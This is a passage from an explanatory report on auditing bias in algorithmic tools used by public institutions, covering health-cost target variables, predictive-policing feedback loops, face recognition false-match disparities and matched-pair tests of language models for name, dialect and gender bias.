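Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%. It also made the model better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. The share was still well below the simulated 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded later, which no model could know in advance.

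Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Chance could easily explain the difference.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target variable that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. An institution looking for a less discriminatory alternative could therefore start with the target variable, which it can change without giving the model anyone's race.

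An evaluator can detect a faulty target variable by taking people with the same score and comparing them on a second measure of what the institution cares about. The test works only if the second measure is sounder than the target. Obermeyer and colleagues' count of chronic conditions would miss undiagnosed illness, but they also had laboratory results that supported the same conclusion. Child welfare agencies have no laboratory test for neglect, so an evaluator who distrusted the court removals that Allegheny County's tool predicts would need another measure, such as hospital records of injuries, which also has gaps. Evaluators face the same difficulty with the arrest records behind COMPAS.

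The comparison also cannot show which patients would benefit most from help. The hospital's programme was based on the assumption that those with the greatest needs would, but measuring patients' costs or illness does not test that assumption.

### Records that leave people out

Even a well-chosen target variable can mislead if the training data do not represent the people the institution serves. Every patient in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had insurance, for example. A public hospital with many uninsured patients could not assume a model trained on those records would work for them.

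Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, explain that police databases do not contain every crime or even a random sample of crimes. Officers record more crime where they patrol, while residents who distrust the police may report less. A heavily policed neighbourhood can therefore have too many records of drug possession and too few of burglary.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Akpinar and colleagues on under-reporting. Akpinar's team generated artificial crimes for Bogotá, then removed some from each district to match how often victims there reported crime. Models trained on the remaining records predicted fewer crime hotspots in districts with low reporting, whatever the true crime rate. This fault would harm victims by leaving them with too little protection.

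An evaluator can look for missing records by comparing an institution's data with an outside source, such as a household survey, but a suitable source may not exist. For example, the National Crime Victimization Survey estimates unreported crime nationally, but it is little help in finding gaps in one city's records. Even if each group's share of the records matches its share of the population, the records may still be less accurate for some groups than for others.

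### Lum and Isaac's simulation of Oakland

Lum and Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimated drug use. They combined a simulated population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

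Lum and Isaac then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, which sold software for predicting where crimes would occur. The algorithm treats each crime as making others nearby more likely, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, and uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each day of 2011, they recorded which squares it would have selected for police to target. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. This disparity came from unrepresentative crime records, without any feedback from the predictions into later records.

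To study feedback, the researchers assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in the squares they targeted, and added these extra crimes to the data used for later predictions. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted squares and elsewhere then kept growing.

All of this was simulated. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that Oakland's police had turned down predictive policing. The 20% figure was an assumption, and the simulation left out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, targeting a square could reduce the number of crimes recorded there.

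Lum responded to other objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by her organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Some critics said that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests. She answered that the Oakland data included incidents without an arrest, and that residents' reports could be unrepresentative too.

Critics also said that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of users' homes is a poor guide to drug crime. Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession and that most drug use takes place indoors. This is only a partial answer, because police are more likely to come across drugs on the street than indoors. Her stronger reply was that the feedback result does not depend on the map of drug users.

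The remaining objection was that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum and Isaac had chosen drugs because a health survey offered an independent comparison. But the choice of crime also affects how strong the feedback is, because officers find many drug offences themselves, whereas burglary victims usually call the police.

### How strong feedback can become

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this difference mathematically. In their model, one officer visits one of two areas each day. The officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. The software chooses the area at random, in proportion to the crimes on record. If *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of recorded crimes, the probability that the next recorded crime comes from B is:

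11*n*B/(10*n*A + 11*n*B)

If the two areas start with equal records, this is only 52%. But each new record from B makes another visit to B more likely. Ensign and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the officer goes to B almost every time, although B has only 52% of the crime. If the areas had identical crime rates, the eventual split of visits would depend on the starting records and luck.

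Residents' reports weaken this effect because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Suppose reports match the true crime rates. If the software gives reports and officers' discoveries equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula implies that B eventually receives 53.6% of visits, close to its fair share. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, B receives 62.4%. Feedback is therefore a much greater risk for drug offences than for burglary, provided residents of both areas are equally willing to report crime.

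Ensign and colleagues also showed that adjusting the data given to the software can prevent runaway feedback. Counting the crimes found per visit instead of the total would serve a similar purpose.

Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore suggests that feedback can arise without advanced software. It also appeared in hot spots policing, which uses simple statistics to send officers to places with many recorded crimes. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot spots policing, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias led to excessive policing of white neighbourhoods, so a city cannot assume that its software would repeat the Oakland pattern.

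An evaluator can test for feedback by simulating a tool's decisions over time, as *FairSense* (2025) does with a policing example. This may reveal a risk before deployment, but the results depend on assumptions about how much extra crime patrols discover. A police department could measure this directly by sending some patrols to randomly chosen areas and comparing what officers find per hour. This comparison would still not identify differences caused by officers searching people more aggressively in some neighbourhoods than in others.

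### Police use in 2026

Evidence from real deployments is limited. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler reported a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which an algorithm chose where to patrol on some days and human analysts chose on others. According to Semsar and colleagues, the trial found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two, but did not examine the long-term effects of feedback. The analysts and the algorithm may also have shared a bias, since both could draw on police records. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol.

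The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 agencies. The company criticised the analysis but did not dispute that the predictions were authentic. Gizmodo's article of the same title, from the same investigation, reported that the software was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer white residents. The pattern is consistent with biased records, but establishing bias would require an independent measure of crime in each area.

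Since then, police have largely stopped using predictive policing as a separate product, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing that year. Chicago had already ended its "heat list" of people rated likely to shoot someone or become victims, after the city's inspector general criticised its unreliable scores and its use of arrests that never led to conviction. In 2024 the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, settled a lawsuit over deputies' repeated visits to people an algorithm had flagged. The office admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and ended the programme permanently.

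Crime prediction continues as part of broader police technology. Geolitica, formerly PredPol, was closing in 2023, and its customers were moving to SoundThinking. In Route Fifty's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023), SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code. But it had acquired another prediction product, HunchLab, in 2018, and the R Street Institute reports that SoundThinking now includes prediction in a wider set of products. The institute is fairly favourable towards more transparent methods, such as mapping the bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings associated with crime. It recommends that police adopt predictive tools cautiously, and only after independent validation and bias audits.

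Federal use is harder to examine. *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) revealed that Border Patrol has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in Washington State and Texas. They analyse financial activity and other data, then pass tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. In one case, a Montana officer told a driver that he had stopped him for an obstructed licence plate. The driver learned of Border Patrol's role only through documents disclosed in his criminal case. An evaluator with only the local police force's records would see a routine traffic stop, and could not tell which drivers the federal team had selected or compare them by race.

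## Unequal error rates in face recognition

Evaluators of face recognition can know for certain whether two test photographs show the same person, while those testing crime predictions rarely know the true crime rate. Tests have found that most face recognition algorithms produce false matches more often for some groups, particularly women and people of African or Asian origin. Whether a false match leads to an arrest also depends on the photograph, the match threshold and what investigators do next.

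### Matching one face or searching millions

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a set of numbers and compares two sets to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. It makes a false match when it links photographs of two different people, and it misses a match when it fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

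The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these algorithms, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* that the scores are not probabilities and that each developer uses its own scale. A dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software shows why the threshold matters. The ACLU found that the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, disproportionately people of colour, with mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, whereas Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for policing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

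One-to-one verification compares a person with a single photograph, such as the one in their passport. One-to-many search compares a photograph with a gallery, such as a police force's mugshots, and each comparison could produce a false match. If the false match rate is *f* and the gallery holds *N* images of other people, a search produces *N* × *f* false matches on average.

| False match rate per comparison | Average false matches, gallery of 1.6 million | Average false matches, gallery of 19 million |
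|---|---|---|
| 1 in 33,000 | 48 | 570 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.6 | 19 |
| 1 in 500 million | 0.003 | 0.04 |

This is an approximation, because some search algorithms do more than repeat one-to-one comparisons, but it shows how accurate a search algorithm has to be. In early 2025, the best algorithm in NIST's tests wrongly identified someone in about one of every 300 searches of 1.6 million mugshots and missed about one correct match in 2,000. That implies roughly one false match per 500 million comparisons, though both the search photos and the database photos were clear mugshots.

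Most false matches link people of the same sex and similar ancestry. A group's risk therefore depends partly on how many of its members are in the gallery. If a city's mugshots include three times as many Black men as white men, a Black man who is not in the gallery is up to three times as likely as a white man who is not in it to be falsely matched, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for both groups.

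Police searches often have no threshold. *Face Recognition*, a 2026 presentation by NIST scientist Patrick Grother, distinguishes automatic identification from investigations, in which the software returns a ranked list of the closest faces for someone to review. If the culprit is not in the gallery, everyone on the list is the wrong person.

### From *Gender Shades* to NIST's current tests

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) brought wide attention to racial and sex differences in facial analysis. They tested how accurately commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Classifying gender is a different task from identifying a person,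 so these figures do not measure how often a police search picks the wrong person.

In 2019, NIST tested identification directly, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. In one-to-one tests, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. NIST also ran searches against 1.6 million FBI mugshots. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that false positives were more common for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

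NIST still tests algorithms as developers submit them. For false matches, it compares more than a billion pairs of high-quality photographs, each showing two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Region of birth stands in for race, which NIST's records do not include. The Federation of American Scientists analysed the results of March 2025. Among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was on average:

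- about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans
- about 4.6 times as high for women as for men
- about 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35

With the top-ranked algorithm, the error rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. The ratio is 358, but extreme ratios between small groups are unreliable. Photographs from different countries may also differ in lighting, cameras and labelling errors. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the federation that error rates in practice differed between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. He has a commercial interest in the question, but he may also have seen photographs more like those his customers use.

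Differences in missed matches are much smaller, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes them largely to poor photography, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. Better cameras and lighting can fix this. False matches vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups.

NIST publishes separate results for one-to-many search and last explained them in December 2025. In one of its examples, East Asian women had a false positive rate about 200 times that of Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was 19 times the Eastern European rate, and in a third, no group of women exceeded three times that rate. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occurred only within each group,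 equal numbers would lower the first ratio to about 60 and raise the second to about 50. A police force therefore cannot assume that NIST's ratios would hold for its own gallery.

### The British police database

The most detailed public test of a deployed police system comes from Britain, where police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database using an algorithm from Cognitec. The Home Office (the interior ministry) commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement laboratory, and published it in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies*. Researchers reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test for London's police and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, divided equally by sex and between Asian, Black and white people.

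With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The researchers then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery, so any match was false. The table gives the share of those searches that produced a false match, along with the hit rate (the share of people in the gallery whom the algorithm found).

| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
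|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Nearly all the false matches for Black people were in searches for women, a pattern that an evaluation by race alone would have missed. The test included only 60 Black women, so their false positive rate of 9.9% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, but the hit rate was lower for Black people (87%) than for white (91%) or Asian people (98%).

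A false match can make a suspect of someone already in the database. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. Based on its arrest figures, Black women would be the subject of about 1% of searches but make up 9% of the wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70, while White men would be the subject of 69% of searches and make up 29% of the wrong candidates.

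As with COMPAS, a stricter threshold can reduce false positives for every group but increase the ratio between groups. When the laboratory gave each group an equal share of searches and used no threshold, the top wrong candidate was a Black woman 20% of the time and a white man 13% of the time. At a threshold of 0.70, those figures fell to about 13% and 1% of all searches, because most searches returned no candidate.

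Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the chiefs reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Many of the lost leads may have been wrong, since the laboratory test still found 92% of the people in the gallery at its strictest setting. But blurred CCTV images also lower the scores of correct matches, and the police figures do not separate the wrong matches lost from the correct ones.

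The Home Office and police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold to the two reporters. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a hit rate of over 99% at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the current threshold is in the range where the disparities are large. The Home Office described the disparities as arising in "a limited set of circumstances".

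In response, the department bought a new algorithm that it said police could use at settings with no significant demographic variation, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The police reissued guidance requiring officers to check every match. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it of the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

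The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some officers had submitted blurred images or images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the software vendor CaraComp. Of these searches, 74% returned at least one possible match, which suggests that police had not gone back to the stricter threshold. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published earlier in November, announced plans for new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

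### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor gave police the surveillance video, and the Michigan State Police used face recognition software to compare a poor-quality still of the thief, who was wearing a cap, with a photo database. The software returned a ranked list of candidates, and an old driver's license photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb, was ninth. An analyst selected him and sent his name to Detroit police as an investigative lead.

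A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to an employee of the security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. Her choice was not independent evidence, because the software had matched Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and she was choosing the photograph that most resembled the same man.

Police obtained a warrant and arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Williams sued under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable seizures, and under Michigan's Elliott-Larsen Civil Rights Act.

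In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Before showing a witness a photograph found by a search, they need independent evidence linking the person pictured to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour, and a review of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce these terms for four years.

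The case does not show whether the software was biased, because the still was poor and an analyst chose the software's ninth-ranked candidate. The line-up rule addresses the failure that made the arrest possible, and it would be useful even if the algorithm were equally accurate for every group.

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search based on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

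The true number is probably higher, because people may never learn that a face search led police to them. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police made and how many arrests followed. New York's police alone attributed 2,878 arrests to face recognition in their first five years of using it. Unequal false match rates could explain the racial pattern, but so could unbalanced mugshot galleries or differences in whom police search for.

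### How far better algorithms solve the problem

Industry groups argue that critics judge the technology by its weakest products. The Security Industry Association (2020) pointed out that NIST had found no detectable differences in false positives for the search algorithms of six suppliers, including suppliers to the FBI and to Customs and Border Protection's system for checking travellers. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, stressed how small the absolute rates could be. Several algorithms had false positive rates of 0.003% or less for Black or Asian women, compared with 0.001% for white men.

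The first argument shows that large disparities are avoidable, so an agency that keeps a poor algorithm cannot defend it as the best available. Britain's police were still using Cognitec software released in 2020, although the company had updated it several times. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, its worst-served group, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between algorithms submitted to NIST in 2018 and 2024. But a high rank for accuracy does not guarantee small differences between groups, as the top-ranked algorithm of March 2025 shows, so a buyer needs the results for the exact version it will use.

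The argument based on small absolute error rates is strongest for one-to-one checks, such as unlocking a phone. If those rates applied to every comparison, a search of 1.6 million faces would produce an average of 48 false matches for the women and 16 for the white men. A search would need a much stricter threshold, and the remaining difference between the groups would depend on the algorithm and the gallery.

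Poor image quality can undo much of the improvement. When the best algorithm for mugshots searched visa photographs using pictures from a kiosk, it missed about one match in 30 instead of one in 500. Poor images also cause false matches. Grother showed that an image of 32 by 24 pixels could get a high similarity score when compared with a normal photograph of a different person. NIST's demographic tests do not use surveillance footage, so they do not measure the size of the differences between demographic groups in the searches that led to arrests like Williams's. The Federation of American Scientists cites some evidence that these differences grow as the task becomes harder.

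Even an excellent algorithm returns wrong candidates if police search for someone who is not in the gallery and set no similarity threshold. Human review may not catch these errors, because the software selects people who resemble the person in the search photo and reviewers can rely too heavily on its results.

### Federal use and Homeland Security's tests

Federal agencies use face recognition in conditions that range from controlled to very difficult. At airports, Customs and Border Protection uses fixed cameras to compare cooperative travellers with photographs on file. US citizens may opt out, but non-citizens must take part. ICE agents using the Mobile Fortify app photograph people in the field, where lighting and pose vary, and a false match could lead to the detention of a citizen.

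The size of federal galleries makes this riskier. If one Mobile Fortify search covered all of the roughly 1.2 billion images available to the app, even a false match rate of one in 500 million would produce 2.4 wrong matches on average. Clearview AI, a company whose software many federal and local investigators use, claims to hold more than 70 billion images collected from the internet. At the same rate, a search of that collection would produce about 140 wrong matches.

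The Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate tests complete systems, including cameras, with volunteers at a facility in Maryland, whereas NIST tests algorithms on stored photographs. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook and colleagues, 2019) analysed the directorate's 2018 test, in which 363 people used eleven commercial systems. Systems took longer to photograph people with darker skin, and their new photographs received lower similarity scores when compared with earlier photographs of the same people. The researchers used the same matching algorithm throughout, but the effect on scores was almost negligible for the most accurate system, so camera quality was responsible for much of the disparity.

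These results can help an airport choose cameras, because lower similarity scores between two photos of the same person lead to missed matches and delays. They do not measure how often a search of a large gallery picks the wrong person, which is the greater danger with Mobile Fortify. To measure that, the department would have to photograph volunteers with agents' phones in realistic conditions, search for them in a gallery that does not contain them, and publish the false positive rates by race, sex and age at the threshold its agents use.

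## Matched-pair tests of language models

In a matched-pair test, evaluators give a language model two versions of a case that are identical except for a signal of a protected characteristic, such as a name, and check whether the output changes. They use this method because a drafted ruling or a summary of case notes, unlike a face match, rarely has a single correct answer to check against. Researchers have found that many models favour women or Black candidates, while others favour men, and that the result can depend on the task and on how the evaluator words the instructions.

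### How to run a test

Nevada's employment department could run such a test on the language model it chose for unemployment appeals:

1. **Choose realistic cases.** The department takes 1,000 closed appeals and removes the claimants' names.
2. **Write two versions of each.** One version has a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. Every other word stays the same. The department uses many names for each group, so that one unusual name cannot decide the result. It could instead vary a pronoun, a stated identity ("a 62-year-old Hispanic woman") or the dialect of the claimant's statement.
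3. **Run both versions.** The model and instructions should be the ones the department will actually use. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the department repeats each run, and also checks how often a ruling changes when the name does not.
4. **Compare the outputs.** Decisions are easy to count. Comparing text takes more work, such as counting how often certain words appear.
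5. **Estimate the gap and its uncertainty.**

Suppose the department first runs each version once. In 930 pairs, both claimants get the same result. In 45 pairs only the claimant with the white name wins, and in 25 only the claimant with the Black name does. If *b* and *c* are these last two numbers and *n* is the number of pairs, then:

gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*

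The gap is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.83, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 points. If the department had compared 1,000 white claimants with 1,000 different Black claimants, and about half of them had won, the margin of error would have been about 4.4 points in either direction, because the appeals themselves would have differed. Pairing removes that source of variation. The department would still need about 11,000 appeals to estimate the gap to within half a point. Repeated runs can't substitute for more appeals, because several answers about one appeal are not independent. The department should average them before calculating the uncertainty.

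A matched-pair test does not require data on any real claimant's race. It also provides causal evidence about a model that has no input field for race, because the evaluator can change a name instead.

### Résumé studies and question-answering benchmarks

The matched-pair design comes from studies of human employers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a survey of the field, traces it to an experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, and others with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Applicants with white names received 50% more calls from employers, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a later experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to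 108 large companies and found a gap of 2.1 points.

Those researchers tested employers filling real jobs. Most tests of language models use invented tasks, so they show how a model can behave but not what any institution has done with it.

Developers also use question-answering benchmarks. One of the best known is BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), from 2021. Such a question might describe an older man and a younger man at a benefits office and ask which of them struggled with the online form. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the older man has relied on a stereotype. Other questions include the missing fact to test whether the model still follows the stereotype when the fact contradicts it.

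BBQ questions have correct answers, so they are easy to score, but a model can learn to avoid obvious stereotypes and still treat people differently when it makes a decision. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of three tasks by Sorokovikova and colleagues, in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers and most pronounced when the models gave advice on negotiating a salary. A public institution therefore learns little about a case-summarising tool from its vendor's benchmark score.

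### Early tests of decisions and dialect

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions in which "yes" was good for the person concerned. Several were about decisions made by public institutions, such as whether to grant parole, welfare benefits, public housing or a work visa. They then filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which produced 9,450 versions.

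The researchers took the probability *p* that the model assigned to "yes", converted it to log odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and compared the result for each group with the result for a 60-year-old white man. An increase of 1 on this scale would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. This measure can reveal a preference too small to change the answer, which a count of answers would miss.

Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and all four other racial groups over white people. It disfavoured people over 60. When the prompts used names instead of stating race and gender, the preferences were smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant. A test only for harm to women and minorities would have missed both the preference in their favour and the bias against older people.

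In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) varied the dialect of the text they gave language models and never mentioned race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, and a second set of tweets in the two dialects whose meanings did not match. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4.

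The models judged a defendant with no evidence except a text the defendant had written. They chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. These figures combine the matched and unmatched tweets, so differences in topic may explain part of each gap, but Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave broadly consistent results. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not adequately explain the pattern.

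When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". Developers had trained both models with human ratings of their answers, which seems to have removed open prejudice without changing how the models responded to dialect. No court sentences people in this way, and all 12 models are now old. The experiment still matters for public institutions because claimants, patients and parents often write to them in their own words, and dialect can be a proxy for race.

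Later research suggests that the problem persists in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found stronger bias when a model compared two tweets directly than when it judged each alone. Extra training reduced the bias for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently in direct comparisons. An agency that uses a model to rank applicants against each other should therefore test it on direct comparisons. One possible cause of the bias is the scarcity of African American English in training data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), it makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and developers' data-cleaning filters remove a disproportionate amount of it.

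### Summaries of care notes in London

The test closest to everyday public work used real social care records from England, where local authorities assess older people's needs and decide what care to provide. Some authorities have begun using language models to summarise the notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the records of 617 older people from one London authority and created a version of each with the person's gender reversed. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 observations.

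Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, showed no significant differences by gender, while Gemma, a Google model from the same year, showed many. Gemma used 15,065 terms related to physical health in its summaries of the male versions and 14,391 in those of the female versions. For terms related to mental health, the counts were 3,623 and 3,351. Gemma also used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

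The difference is clearer in individual summaries. Gemma wrote that one man had received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". For the female version of the same record, it wrote "subsequent health complications" instead. It described another man as having a complex medical history, and his female counterpart as "living alone in a town house".

To find out whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men or left them out for women, Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original record. He found only 18 cases across all the models, so omission was the main cause. Omissions are hard for a social worker to notice because everything in the summary is true.

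The total gap in physical health terms was only about 5%, and Rickman did not test whether social workers reading the summaries would have offered women less care. But the authority could easily have avoided the risk by using Llama 3, which did the same job without a measurable difference. Rickman also had to test his method of measurement. He considered three programs for rating the tone of the summaries and dropped one because it gave different ratings to the original male and female records, which differed only in gender.

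### Hiring tests in 2025 and 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design of Kline, Rose and Walters to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of about 6,000 real job advertisements and asked the models to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name.

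GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured white names. It chose only the white candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, which is about the same as Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

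Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trying to remove bias first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but their evidence for the starting point comes from a single model. Tamkin and colleagues had already found that Claude 2.0, another 2023 model, favored women and non-white people, so the developer may matter as much as the date.

A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points overall, but the name changed its answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, including about 1,460 in which it favoured the white candidate. Even the most stable model changed its answer in 547 pairs. The researchers had set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so chance should explain little of this. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in nearly a million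 résumé summaries. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulated hiring process, the effects went in both directions, so an audit that compared group averages could miss them. An institution should report both the average gap and how often the name changed the result.

Other tasks produce the opposite gender bias. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that combined two genders with six racial or ethnic groups. All five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. With GPT-4o-mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899 a year. Differences by race were less consistent.

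The male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as in name, title and pronouns. The men were "decisive" and the women "empathetic", for example. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. With the descriptions held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when the models were prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they were prompted to act as a senior expert with fairness training. The male descriptions raised it in every case. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

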